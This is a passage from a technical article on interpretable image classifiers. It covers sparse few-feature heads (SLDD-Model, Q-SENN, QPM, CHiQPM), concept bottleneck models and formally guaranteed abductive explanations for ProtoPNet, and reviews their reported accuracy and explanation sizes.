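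Nauta and colleagues argue that low purity isn't always a fault. A prototype for "anything bright blue", human skin or tree leaves makes sense to a person without matching any one body part. They also tested PIP-Net on PartImageNet, which has outlined parts for 158 classes of animals and objects. They counted every patch with a presence score above 0.5, not just the top ten, and found that 92 per cent of a prototype's patches overlapped with the same part. But overlapping with a part is easier than containing its centre. PIP-Net's accuracy on this dataset was also lower, at 85 per cent compared with 91 per cent for an ordinary ConvNeXt.

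*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) accepts the criticism and states that users often find PIP-Net parts conceptually unclear. It introduces YoursProtoP, which starts from a PIP-Net and uses a user's feedback to split the prototypes they find unclear.

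## Classifiers limited to a few features per class

PIP-Net's training makes its final layer sparse without aiming at a particular number of features. A group at Leibniz University Hannover instead fixes the number, usually at five per class. They cite a 1956 psychology paper, which estimated that a person can consider seven things at once, plus or minus two. Fixing the number still leaves open how accurate the classifier stays and whether its features mean anything. The group's experiments help separate the effect of disentangling from that of sparsity because they compare networks whose explanations are equally long but whose features overlap to different degrees.

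In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) built the first of these classifiers, the SLDD-Model ("sparse low-dimensional decision"), from ordinary image networks. It has no prototypes. Each feature is one coordinate of the embedding space, averaged over all patches of the image, and each class score is a weighted sum of a few features.

### Choosing fifty features and fine-tuning them

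Norrenbrock and colleagues first train a ResNet50, which has 2,048 features, on the class labels in the usual way, but with one extra loss that spreads the features over the image. They then pick 50 of those features with an adapted version of glm-saga, an existing algorithm that fits a linear layer while penalising its weights. The algorithm starts with a penalty strong enough to keep every weight at zero and relaxes it step by step.

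The adaptation makes features enter one at a time. Let $w_l$ be the list of feature $l$'s weights for all classes. After each update, the algorithm replaces it with

$$w_l \leftarrow \frac{\|w_l\|_2 - \lambda_1}{(1+\lambda_2)\,\|w_l\|_2}\; w_l$$

if $\|w_l\|_2$ exceeds $\lambda_1$ and the feature is either in the pool already or has the largest norm of all features outside it. Every other feature gets zero weights. The two constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the penalty relaxes. As soon as a new feature keeps non-zero weights, it joins the pool and the algorithm starts again, until the pool holds 50.

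A second run of glm-saga, on the 50 features alone, produces a series of decreasingly sparse heads. Norrenbrock and colleagues take one with at most ten weights per class and delete the smallest weights until an average of five per class remain. They then freeze this head and train the rest of the network for another 40 passes so that the features adapt to the remaining weights.

Limiting the pool to 50 features matters as much as limiting each class to five weights. If the pool had more features than classes, each class could have a feature of its own. On CUB, 200 species with five weights each make 1,000 weights, so each of the 50 features is shared by 20 species on average. A pool of 50 still allows more than two million different sets of five, which is plenty for telling 200 species apart.

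### The feature diversity loss

The extra loss rewards features for responding in different places. Write $m^l_{ij}$ for the value of feature $l$ at cell $(i,j)$ of the grid, $f_l$ for its average over the grid, and $w_{\hat c l}$ for its weight in the score of the predicted class $\hat c$. Then

$$\hat s^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{e^{m^l_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{m^l_{i'j'}}} \cdot \frac{f_l}{\max f} \cdot \frac{|w_{\hat c l}|}{\|w_{\hat c}\|_2}, \qquad L_{\text{div}} = -\sum_{i,j} \max_l \, \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}.$$

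The first factor is a softmax over the cells, so each feature's values sum to 1 over the image. (PIP-Net instead applies its softmax across the features within each patch.) The other two factors reduce this sum for features that are faint in the image or contribute little to the predicted class.

Suppose, ignoring the last two factors, that an image has only two cells and two equally important features. If both features put 0.9 on the left cell and 0.1 on the right, the maxima of the two cells add up to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. If one feature puts 0.9 on the left cell and the other puts 0.9 on the right, the maxima add up to 1.8, so the loss is lower.

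"Disentangled" therefore means something different here than in TesNet or concept whitening. The loss separates features by their location in the image and places no condition on directions in the embedding space. It would penalise having one feature for a wing's colour and another for the same wing's stripes, though a person might want both. But it also directly discourages features that repeat the same wing, as one of AMP's terms does.

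### Equal size, with and without the loss

Norrenbrock and colleagues trained the SLDD-Model with and without the diversity loss on four datasets, including NABirds (555 kinds of bird) and FGVC-Aircraft (100 aircraft models). The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet50, averaged over five runs. The last column measures how much the five most heavily weighted features of the predicted class differ in location. It would be 20 if all five always responded in the same cell, and 100 if each responded in its own cell.

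| Dataset | Diversity loss | All 2,048 features | 5 of 50, before fine-tuning | 5 of 50, after fine-tuning | Diversity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | no | 86.6 | 79.5 | 83.4 | 46.5 |
| | yes | 86.6 | 81.7 | 84.0 | 72.6 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | no | 90.0 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 44.0 |
| | yes | 91.4 | 89.8 | 90.1 | 73.9 |
| NABirds | no | 84.2 | 77.3 | 80.7 | 35.1 |
| | yes | 84.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 85.3 |
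| Stanford Cars | no | 93.2 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 43.7 |
| | yes | 93.6 | 91.1 | 92.0 | 74.8 |

This is close to a controlled test, since both rows of each pair use the same architecture, pool and number of weights per class. At equal size, the loss raises the final accuracy by 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points. Some of that gain is unrelated to short explanations, because on three of the four datasets the loss also improves the network that still uses all its features. A fairer measure is the drop in accuracy from 2,048 features to five. This drop is 1.9 to 3.5 points without the loss and 1.3 to 2.7 with it. The loss reduces the drop by 0.5 to 0.8 points on every dataset, a consistent but small improvement.

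Fine-tuning contributes more. On CUB without the diversity loss, adapting the features to the frozen head recovers 3.9 of the 7.1 points lost. On ImageNet, where Norrenbrock and colleagues skipped the first training stage and started from a standard pretrained network, fine-tuning raised accuracy with five of 50 features from 44.8 to 72.8 per cent, compared with 76.1 for the full network. Most of the accuracy of these short explanations comes from features that have adjusted to a sparse head, with or without the diversity loss.

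The appendix of *Take 5* reports a variant of the diversity loss without the factor $f_l / \max f$, so the loss also spreads out features that are barely present in the image. On CUB, the variant's features are as spread out as before (73.3 instead of 72.6), but its accuracy is 83.4 per cent, the same as without any diversity loss. On aircraft and cars it keeps about half of the accuracy gain. Separating the features' locations is evidently not enough to preserve accuracy. The image must also contain the features and the class must use them, which seems closer to "five different pieces of evidence" than to disentangling in general. Two older diversity losses from other groups barely changed where the features were located, and on CUB they made the short version slightly less accurate than it was with no diversity loss.

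### When a feature stands for a whole class

A short explanation can be accurate but uninformative. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of pretrained weights for ResNet50. With the newer set, glm-saga fits a head that classifies ImageNet with 66 per cent accuracy using an average of 1.1 features per class. But a feature that identifies one of the 1,000 classes on its own is a class detector, and "it is a Doberman because the Doberman feature responded" explains nothing. The Hannover group therefore uses the older weights.

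To detect the problem, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, measure *dependence*, the average share of a class score that comes from its strongest feature. If five features contributed equally, dependence would be 20 per cent. The SLDD-Model scores 46.9 per cent on CUB, so on average one of the five features supplies nearly half of the class score.

Q-SENN, their second classifier, addresses this by restricting each weight to $+\alpha$, 0 or $-\alpha$. If a feature has a weight of 3 for one sparrow and 1 for nineteen other species, a stronger response raises that sparrow's score most, and training can turn the feature into a detector for that sparrow. If all twenty weights are equal, a stronger response raises all twenty scores equally, so the feature is useful only if the species share it. Q-SENN also repeats the cycle of computing the head and fine-tuning several times,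 so that connections that reflect only accidents of the training set can drop out.

| Version (CUB) | Accuracy | Diversity | Dependence | Match with labelled attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-SENN | 85.9 | 78.1 | 30.0 | 2.2 |
| without three-valued weights | 85.4 | 64.4 | 46.8 | 3.1 |
| without repetition | 85.9 | 70.9 | 29.2 | 1.7 |

All three versions use an average of five features per class and train with the diversity loss. Restricting the weights to three values still spreads the features much further apart, without reducing accuracy. Here a constraint on the head made the features more separate, whereas designers usually describe the effect as running the other way. The last column shows how much more strongly a feature responds when a bird has the annotated attribute that suits the feature best, such as a red wing. By this measure, the three-valued weights made the features match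 human descriptions less well, even though the features were more distinct from one another.

Limiting the number of features can also help a classifier cope with misleading backgrounds. TravelingBirds is a version of CUB in which each species has a typical background during training and a random one in the test. An ordinary ResNet50's accuracy falls from 86.7 per cent on CUB to 39.4 per cent on TravelingBirds, while Q-SENN reaches 67.3 per cent. Stricter limits raise accuracy on this dataset. Norrenbrock and colleagues reason that a network with so little capacity can't learn all the misleading backgrounds and has to rely on more general features.

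### QPM and the one feature that differs

The third classifier, by Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, gives every class exactly five features, all with a weight of 1. The score of a species is then the plain sum of five numbers. Instead of adding features one by one, QPM chooses the pool and all the connections together by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem in which variables may be multiplied in pairs:

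$$\max_{W,\,s} \;\; \sum_{c,d} a_{c,d}\, w_{c,d}\, s_d \;-\; s^\top R\, s \;+\; b^\top s .$$

Here $s_d$ is 1 if feature $d$ joins the pool, and $w_{c,d}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. The first term favours giving each class features that correlate with it, where $a_{c,d}$ is the correlation between feature $d$ and class $c$ over the training images. The matrix $R$ records how similarly two features correlate with the classes, and its term penalises pools that contain near-duplicates. The last term favours features that respond in a small area. The pool must have 50 features, each class must use five, and no two classes can use the same five. For birds and cars, a commercial solver usually needs less than four hours.

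| Network (ResNet50) | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet | Pool on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 | 2,048 |
| About 5 per class, features unchanged | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 | 809 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 | 50 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 50 |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 50 |

The second row applies a sparse head to an ordinary network without changing its features. This lowers ImageNet accuracy by 18 points, whereas QPM loses about 2 with a far smaller pool of features. Five-item explanations therefore work well in a retrained embedding space but not in an ordinary one, though retraining changes much more than the overlap between features.

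Norrenbrock and colleagues solved the problem both with and without QPM's term for near-duplicates, which allows a narrower comparison. Every network had 50 features and five per class. With the term, the average cosine similarity between each selected feature and its closest neighbour in the pool fell from 0.34 to 0.23, and accuracy on CUB rose from 84.6 to 85.0 per cent. In the version that also favours local features, accuracy rose from 84.4 to 85.1 per cent. Separating features by which images they respond to therefore raised accuracy by about half a percentage point, similar to the gain from separating them by location. The two kinds of separation are different, though, since the term for near-duplicates slightly lowered the diversity of locations.

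The equal weights make classes easy to compare. A QPM trained on ImageNet represents the Rottweiler and the Doberman with four shared features and one feature on the head that differs between them. The shared features cancel out, so the choice between the two breeds depends only on which head feature responds more strongly. This also explains why the network confuses the breeds when the head is hidden. On CUB, the same method separates the shiny cowbird from the bronzed cowbird by the red eye, which a bird guide also recommends.

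TesNet's subspace separation loss pushes all classes apart, including species that look alike, whereas QPM has no such term. To test whether similar species get similar descriptions, Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of species that CUB's annotators had described most similarly and divided the similarity of their weights in the network by the similarity of the human descriptions. QPM scores 47.9 per cent, the ordinary ResNet50 34.0 and PIP-Net 6.7. PIP-Net does badly because many of its prototypes are used for one or two species. On average, about 24 per cent of what a PIP-Net prototype responds to belongs to a single species, compared with 3 per cent for a QPM feature.

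These numbers don't show that each of the five features is a single concept. Norrenbrock and colleagues think it likely that some QPM features still respond to several unrelated things, and they didn't try to measure this. They also write in *Q-SENN* that measuring interpretability for people requires experiments with people.

### CHiQPM, which can stop before naming the species

Pairs like the two cowbirds are rare in QPM. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) make them more common in its successor, CHiQPM, by adding a constraint to the quadratic program. They list the pairs of classes that the original network treats as most alike and require most of these pairs to share all features but one. Taking the constraint too far forces classes with too little in common to share features, which lowers accuracy. They also add a loss during fine-tuning and set negative feature values to zero,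 so that CHiQPM classifies images using only features that are present.

CHiQPM can also give a less specific answer with a shorter explanation. For each class, it sorts that class's features by how strongly they respond in the image. It can then predict every species that has the same $n$ strongest features, in the same order, as the most likely species. In one example, the network uses three features per class, and the photograph shows a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is pale and hard to see. Two features identify a black bird, but the eye feature barely responds. The network predicts a set of black birds that includes the correct species, and the explanation consists of those two features.

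To decide how far to go, the researchers use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out images to set a threshold so that the predicted set misses the true class no more often than a chosen rate, say 10 per cent. This guarantee holds on average over many images like the held-out ones, whereas a sufficient set gives a guarantee for a particular image. Norrenbrock and colleagues report that CHiQPM keeps 99 per cent of the accuracy of networks without such limits when it has to name a single class.

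### Why sparse weights can separate features

Q-SENN's ablation suggested that limits on the head can separate features. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle et al., 2022) formalises this idea for many prediction tasks that share one embedding space, each with its own linear head. It proves that if a task depends on only a few of the underlying factors, a disentangled space combined with a sparse head can generalise better. It also proves that if the tasks are varied enough, penalising the number of features each head uses can itself produce the disentangled space.

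The second result builds on the red-plumage score, which needs one weight in a clean space and 64 after a rotation. An ordinary head can undo the rotation without increasing the loss, but a penalty on the number of weights raises the loss when the head needs more of them. If many tasks each depend on a few factors, this penalty favors the clean space.

Scores that mix many factors can need fewer weights in a rotated space, so the theorem assumes that each task depends on few factors, that the heads are linear, and that different tasks use different combinations of factors. Specifically, for each factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the others. Suppose every species that depends on bill colour also depended on bill shape. The colour coordinate could then contain some information about shape without any head needing an extra weight, so sparsity wouldn't separate the two.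 The result doesn't conflict with Locatello's theorem that images alone can't determine the factors, because it also uses task labels and assumes sparsity.

If each bird species is treated as a task with five weights, the theory offers a reason why fine-tuning under a frozen sparse head might yield cleaner features. This is only an analogy, because the species compete within a single classifier and the Hannover group decides which weights are non-zero before the features adapt, whereas the theorem concerns the sparsest solution overall. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* recovered the factors in regression tasks on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and leaves nonlinear heads for future work. The theorem also does not guarantee that people have names for the factors it recovers.

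If the analogy holds, though, a correlation between disentangled axes and short explanations would not by itself show that disentangling shortens explanations, because the demand for short explanations may have caused the disentangling.

### Concept bottleneck models and the trouble with random concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* predicts a list of concepts named in advance, such as "red wing" or "needle-shaped bill", from the image, and then predicts the class from the concept scores alone. The original version learns the concepts from labels. On CUB it uses 112 attributes, and every class score can depend on all of them. In the comparison in *Take 5*, such a model reached 80.1 per cent on CUB with the Inception-v3 network, while the SLDD-Model reached 78.3 per cent with five of 50 unnamed features. Later versions avoid the labelling because a language model suggests the concepts, and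 CLIP or a similar model scores how well each one fits the image.

The main objection to these models is that their accuracy may have nothing to do with the concepts. *VLG-CBM* (2024) cites the finding that models with randomly chosen concepts can be about as accurate as the best concept bottleneck models. This looks absurd until one writes out the computation. Let $x$ be an image embedding with $d$ coordinates, and let the scores of $k$ concepts be $Ax$, where each row of the matrix $A$ belongs to one concept. A linear head $W$ turns these into the class scores $WAx$. If there are at least as many concepts as coordinates, a random $A$ almost certainly has rank $d$, and then the head can choose

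$$W = V A^{+}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad W A x = V x,$$

for any linear classifier $V$ whatever, where $A^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. With 1,000 random words and a 768-dimensional embedding, the concept layer loses no information, and the head simply undoes it. A user would then see weights on "violin" and "Tuesday" next to a correct bird species.

The trick needs many weights per class. With five, the direction that a class score measures in the embedding space has to be a combination of only five concept directions. Even the best five out of 1,000 random directions in 768 dimensions capture only about 6 per cent of the squared length of a given direction. That is why *VLG-CBM* proposes to compare models at the same *number of effective concepts*, the average number of non-zero weights per class:

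$$\text{NEC}(W) = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\,[\,w_{c,j} \neq 0\,],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. This is the quantity that the Hannover group sets to five.

The model named in the paper's title trains its concept layer with an object detector, which checks whether a suggested concept is visible in the picture and where. At five effective concepts, it was more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models on five benchmarks, by 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points. Averaged over several values of NEC, its smallest lead was 0.45 points. Models with almost the same accuracy when they use many concepts can therefore differ widely when they use five. The comparison holds explanation size constant, so the lead must come from the information in the concept scores. But the detector changes both the training labels and the separation between concepts, and the lead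 may come from correct labels.

A low NEC rules out only one kind of empty explanation. The ResNet50 with 1.1 features per class would easily meet a low NEC limit, although its features are class detectors. Even five of the graded scores that Mahinpei and colleagues studied can carry information about other concepts.

### Named concepts along a path

A last method limits the number of concepts per image instead of the number of weights per class. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, CVPR 2026) leaves CLIP unchanged and writes each image embedding $x$ as a sum of a few vectors with known meanings. These vectors are the columns of a matrix $D$, called the dictionary, and the task is to find coefficients $z$, most of them zero, such that $x \approx Dz$. The standard procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, picks the column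 most closely aligned with $x$, fits its coefficient, subtracts the result and looks for the column that best matches what is left. After $k$ rounds the explanation has $k$ concepts, which can include both "animal" and "vehicle" for a picture of a cat.

Nguyen and colleagues prevent this with a tree of categories, in which "polar bear" is a child of "bear" and "bear" a descendant of "animal". The vector of a class is the average embedding of its images, and the vector of a broader category is the average of its children. The dictionary contains the differences between each category and its parent. In a shortened tree, a polar bear then becomes

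$$a_{\text{polar bear}} = a_{\text{animal}} + (a_{\text{bear}} - a_{\text{animal}}) + (a_{\text{polar bear}} - a_{\text{bear}}),$$

and the last term stands for what distinguishes polar bears from other bears, perhaps white fur. Their search may only move from a category to one of its children, so the chosen concepts always form a path down the tree. It follows several candidate paths at once, up to 32 on ImageNet, so that one early mistake doesn't ruin the result.

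For the search to work well, descendants should lie in a narrow cone around their ancestor, the cones of siblings shouldn't overlap, and the difference between a child's vector and its parent's should be perpendicular to the parent's. Making "bear" more specific then doesn't change how much "bear" the image contains. This requires far fewer perpendicular directions than making all concepts perpendicular to each other. A tree with $L$ levels and up to $b$ children per category needs at least $L + b - 1$ dimensions. The ImageNet tree has 14 levels and up to 25 children per category, so it needs at least 38 dimensions, compared with the 768 that CLIP has.

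Nguyen and colleagues find this geometry in CLIP without training for it. The cosines between parents and the child-minus-parent differences are close to zero, unlike those of random pairings. Part of this agreement is automatic, because if a parent is the average of its children, the differences add up to zero and so do their dot products with the parent. Only the spread of these products around zero is informative.

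They plot accuracy, precision and recall against the number of concepts per image. Precision is the share of chosen concepts that lie on the true path, and recall is the share of the true path that the explanation includes. CIFAR-100 is a dataset of small everyday images with a five-level tree, and ImageNette contains ten ImageNet classes with a four-level tree. On both, the method has the highest precision and recall when the number of concepts equals the depth of the tree, with accuracy comparable to that of the other methods. On ImageNet, with 14 concepts and few training images per class, it leads the other interpretable methods, including concept bottleneck models, on all three measures.

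Orthogonal matching pursuit used the same dictionary in these tests, so the better recovery comes from restricting the search to paths, not from a cleaner space or a shorter explanation. The tree also determines how long a complete explanation must be. Five concepts can cover at most 36 per cent of a path with 14 levels, so a limit of five would cut off the most specific concepts on the deepest paths. The last difference on a path is also a problem because it belongs to only one class. "Animal, bear, polar bear" is a consistent description, but its last item names the answer, much as a class detector does.

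## How many prototypes it takes to guarantee a prediction

Even if each class's score uses only five features, a reader may need to know more than those five values to be certain of the prediction, because it also depends on how high the other classes could score. Soria and colleagues, whose paper on abductive latent explanations appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, measured how many prototypes it takes to guarantee ProtoPNet's prediction. On CUB the average was 239, while ProtoPNet's standard display shows ten.

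Soria and colleagues work in formal explainable AI, where every explanation comes with a proof that the stated facts guarantee the prediction. Earlier methods explained predictions by listing pixels. Soria and colleagues argue that pixels are the wrong unit for people, and that the proofs usually need an external solver, a program that searches for counterexamples and becomes very slow on realistic images. Their method uses facts about prototypes and patches instead, and needs no solver.

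### What the guarantee covers

Write $v$ for the photograph, $f$ for the feature extractor, $\kappa$ for the whole classifier and $c = \kappa(v)$ for the predicted class. A set $E$ of facts about $f(v)$ is an abductive latent explanation (ALE) if

$$\forall x \in \mathcal F:\quad \phi_E\big(f(x), f(v)\big) \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c .$$

Here $\mathcal F$ contains every possible input image, and $\phi_E(f(x), f(v))$ means that the facts in $E$ hold for $x$ as they do for $v$. The set of all facts always guarantees the prediction, since the similarities between all patches and all prototypes determine the class scores. $E$ is subset-minimal if, for every proper subset $E'$, some image matches $v$ on the facts in $E'$ but gets a different class from $v$.

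A subset-minimal set need not be the smallest one. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proved that finding the smallest set is NP-complete when the facts concern pixels or other input features, even if all unlisted features take fixed default values. This means no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. Reliably getting close to the smallest size is also intractable. Soria and colleagues settle for subset-minimal sets, which can be found in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the explanation's length.

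### The worst case for the royal penguin

To prove that a set is sufficient, Soria and colleagues look at each rival class $k$ and calculate its lead over the predicted class:

$$h_k(a) - h_c(a) = \sum_j (w_{jk} - w_{jc})\,a_j + (b_k - b_c),$$

where $h$ is a class score, $a_j$ the activation of prototype $j$, $w_{jk}$ its weight for class $k$, and $b_k$ a constant. The stated facts confine each activation to a range. Each activation affects the lead separately, so the rival does best if $a_j$ is at the top of its range wherever $w_{jk} \ge w_{jc}$ and at the bottom everywhere else. If the rival doesn't lead even then, it can't win with any activations in those ranges. The check takes one calculation per rival, which makes 199 for a bird.

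In the earlier toy network, the royal penguin class has one competing class, the emperor penguin. The emperor penguin's score minus the royal penguin's is $10a_1 + 10a_2 + 2a_3 - 10a_4 - 15a_5$, with the prototypes numbered in the order of the table.

| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back | Royal beak | Yellow crests | Emperor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual photograph | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | −68 |
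| Worst case, royal beak stated | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +96 |
| Worst case, neck patch stated too | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 0 | −14 |

If the explanation includes only the royal beak, the emperor could still win by 96 points. Adding the neck patch limits the other three activations to at most 3, which makes the emperor lose by at least 14, so these two facts are enough to guarantee the prediction.

The neck patch is a strange reason for calling the bird a royal penguin, because it is typical of emperors. It helps the proof because prototypes are listed in order of activation and its activation is low, so any prototype left off the list can't have a higher one. This ordering can also force in facts of little use. If the black back had an activation of 5, it would have to come before the neck patch. The emperor could still win by 30 points after the first two facts, so the guarantee would take three.

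### Three ways to limit the unlisted activations

The penguin example used the *top-k* method, which caps each unlisted activation at the weakest listed one. It counts prototypes without using their positions in the embedding space.

The other two methods use that geometry and count pairs of one patch and one prototype, which are smaller units than activations. The penguin photograph's four patches and the five prototypes make 20 pairs. One pair proves that the royal beak's activation is at least 8, because an activation is the maximum over all patches. Proving that the emperor beak's activation is at most 1 requires a limit for every patch. Without geometry, the guarantee would take 13 pairs: four for each of the two emperor prototypes, four for the black back and one for the royal beak.

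Geometry can replace some of them. The *triangle inequality* says that if a patch $z$ lies at a known distance from prototype $p_j$, its distance from another prototype $p_i$ satisfies

$$|d(z,p_j) - d(p_j,p_i)| \;\le\; d(z,p_i) \;\le\; d(z,p_j) + d(p_j,p_i).$$

The distances between prototypes are part of the trained network, so the reader doesn't have to get them from the photograph. If several pairs are available for a patch, the method uses the one that gives the tightest limit.

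The *hypersphere* method combines pairs. A patch at distance $r_1$ from one prototype and $r_2$ from another lies where two spheres meet. Soria and colleagues enclose this intersection in the smallest possible ball. If the prototypes are $d$ apart, the ball's radius is

$$r_3 = \frac{2}{d}\sqrt{s(s-d)(s-r_1)(s-r_2)}, \qquad s = \tfrac12(d + r_1 + r_2).$$

This is the height $r_3$ of a triangle with sides $d$, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The ball's centre is the foot of that height, which lies on the line through both prototypes at a distance of $\sqrt{r_1^2 - r_3^2}$ from the first. It is on the side facing the second prototype unless $r_2^2 > r_1^2 + d^2$, a case that the printed formula leaves out. Each further pair cuts the ball with another sphere and can only shrink it, whereas a further triangle may add nothing.

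Neither method is always better. In a made-up example, two prototypes lie at (0, 0) and (6, 0), with zeros in all other coordinates, and a patch is at distance 5 from both. The enclosing ball has centre (3, 0) and radius 4. The table shows what this implies about the patch's distance from a third prototype.

| Third prototype | Triangle inequality | Hyperspheres | Distances actually possible |
|---|---|---|---|
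| (10, 0) | 5 to 9 | 3 to 11 | 8.06 |
| (3, 12) | 7.4 to 17.4 | 8 to 16 | 8 to 16 |

In the first row, the three prototypes are on one line, so the two known distances determine the third exactly, but both methods leave a wide range for it. The hypersphere method does worse there because it allows the patch to be anywhere in the ball, including places much closer than 5 to a prototype.

ProtoPNet computes similarity with a logarithm that is steep near zero, so slack in the limits on a small distance can greatly raise the highest possible similarity. If the limits allow a distance of zero and the constant $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the similarity could be as high as 9.2. In the worst case, a rival's prototype reaches this maximum even if only one of the 49 patches has limits this loose.

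### Adding pairs and then removing them

The top-k algorithm sorts the activations and adds them to a list, highest first. After each addition, it repeats the worst-case check and rules out the rival classes that can no longer win, stopping when none remain. Because the order never changes, it finds the shortest sufficient list that takes activations in that order without skipping any.

For pairs, Soria and colleagues use two passes. The first repeatedly adds the closest patch-prototype pair not yet in the set, recalculates all the limits and checks again, until the set guarantees the prediction. A variant spreads the additions across patches so that one patch doesn't get many pairs while others stay unlimited. The second pass tries removing each pair, and puts it back and marks it as necessary only if the guarantee fails without it. A pair that is necessary in a large set stays necessary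 when the set shrinks, so one attempt per pair is enough.

The result depends on the order of removal and on rounding. Soria and colleagues found sizeable errors in the distances computed by standard Python libraries, so they sometimes widened the limits to be safe. This may have changed the size of the sets.

### ProtoPNet on seven datasets

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet per dataset, starting with ten prototypes per class. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images of everyday things. One Oxford dataset covers 102 kinds of flower, and the other covers 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The table gives the average number of prototypes that the top-k method needed to guarantee a prediction.

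| Dataset | Accuracy | Prototypes at the start | Needed, all images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 90% | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 82% | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB | 84% | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72% | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
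| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On every dataset except MNIST, it takes more than ten prototypes on average to guarantee a prediction. On CIFAR-100, it takes about 90 per cent of all the prototypes in the network. Most of the prototypes needed belong to classes other than the predicted one. For birds, only ten prototypes belong to the predicted species, so at least 207 of the 217 needed for a correct prediction belong to other species.

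A simplified head, in which each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others, helps explain such long lists. A rival class whose ten prototypes are all off the list could still score up to ten times the weakest listed activation. If the predicted class's own activations add up to 15, the list has to continue until it reaches an activation below 1.5, and it has to include every prototype of any species above that level. The list is short if activations drop sharply after the class's own prototypes, and long if hundreds of prototypes match the photograph moderately well.

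The datasets are in almost the same order by explanation size as by accuracy, with only CUB out of place. Seven datasets that differ in many other ways can't prove a connection, but two networks can also be compared on birds alone. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an October 2025 workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, reported results for a less accurate ProtoPNet, also with 2,000 prototypes. It classified 68 per cent of CUB images correctly and needed 427 prototypes on average, 306 for correct predictions and 673 for wrong ones. The later network needs 239 on average. If the sets for correct and wrong predictions had stayed the same size, the lower error rate would have reduced the average only to about 365, so the sets must also have become smaller. The later network may have had a different feature extractor, which could account for both the higher accuracy and the smaller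 sets. Both were ordinary ProtoPNets, so a change in size this large doesn't require a new disentangling method.

Wrong predictions need larger sets than correct ones on all six datasets where the sample contained errors. This makes sense if wrong predictions usually win by a small margin, since a small lead takes more facts to secure. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of an explanation as a sign of uncertainty, but they don't compare it with the gap between the two highest scores, which needs no extra computation. The pattern also affects comparisons of average size. On Stanford Cars, the 10 per cent of predictions that are wrong account for more than half of the average of 24.9. A method that corrected those errors would appear to shorten explanations even if it left every other explanation unchanged.

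### Counting pairs instead of prototypes

The next table shows the number of patch-prototype pairs. Soria and colleagues computed these numbers on five random images per class, except on CIFAR-10. The hypersphere method exceeded a two-day limit on the last four datasets.

| Dataset | Patches | All possible pairs | Triangle, correct | Triangle, wrong | Hyperspheres, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
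| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 1,000 | 276.7 | 394.3 | 574.4 |
| MNIST | 16 | 1,600 | 6.2 | none sampled | 675 |
| Oxford Flowers | 16 | 16,320 | 394.8 | 973.5 | |
| Oxford Pets | 49 | 18,130 | 748.9 | 18,130 | |
| Stanford Cars | 49 | 96,040 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 | |
| CUB | 49 | 98,000 | 670.9 | 98,000 | |

For a correctly classified bird, guaranteeing the prediction takes 671 pairs with the triangle inequality and 217 prototypes with top-k. Which is smaller depends on the unit. Soria and colleagues multiply the number of prototypes by the number of patches, because each activation is the maximum of 49 similarities. By that count, top-k takes about 10,600, and the triangle inequality's explanation is sixteen times smaller. This is a reasonable way to count constraints, but a person would read "the best match for this prototype is 3.2" as a single fact.

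The two CIFAR networks avoid this problem because they have one patch per image, so a pair and an activation are the same thing. For correct predictions on CIFAR-10, the set shrinks from 36.9 facts with top-k to 6.6 with the triangle inequality. The network, embedding space and prototypes are identical in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the triangle-inequality method, which draws more conclusions from each fact and then prunes the set.

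Some of the other values are hard to accept. With 16 patches, a guarantee should take at least 16 pairs, since a patch with no stated distance could match a rival's prototype perfectly. In *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria and colleagues give the number of patches as the minimum size, but the MNIST average is 6.2. For wrong predictions on CUB and Oxford Pets, the sets contain every possible pair. All 98,000 are unlikely to be necessary, because the other 1,999 distances for the same patch would usually limit a single missing one closely. The search may have ended without pruning any pairs. These cases also distort the overall CUB average of 10,653 pairs, since wrong predictions account for about 94 per cent of it. According to the paper's text, wrong predictions on Oxford Flowers also need all pairs, which doesn't fit the 973.5 in its table.

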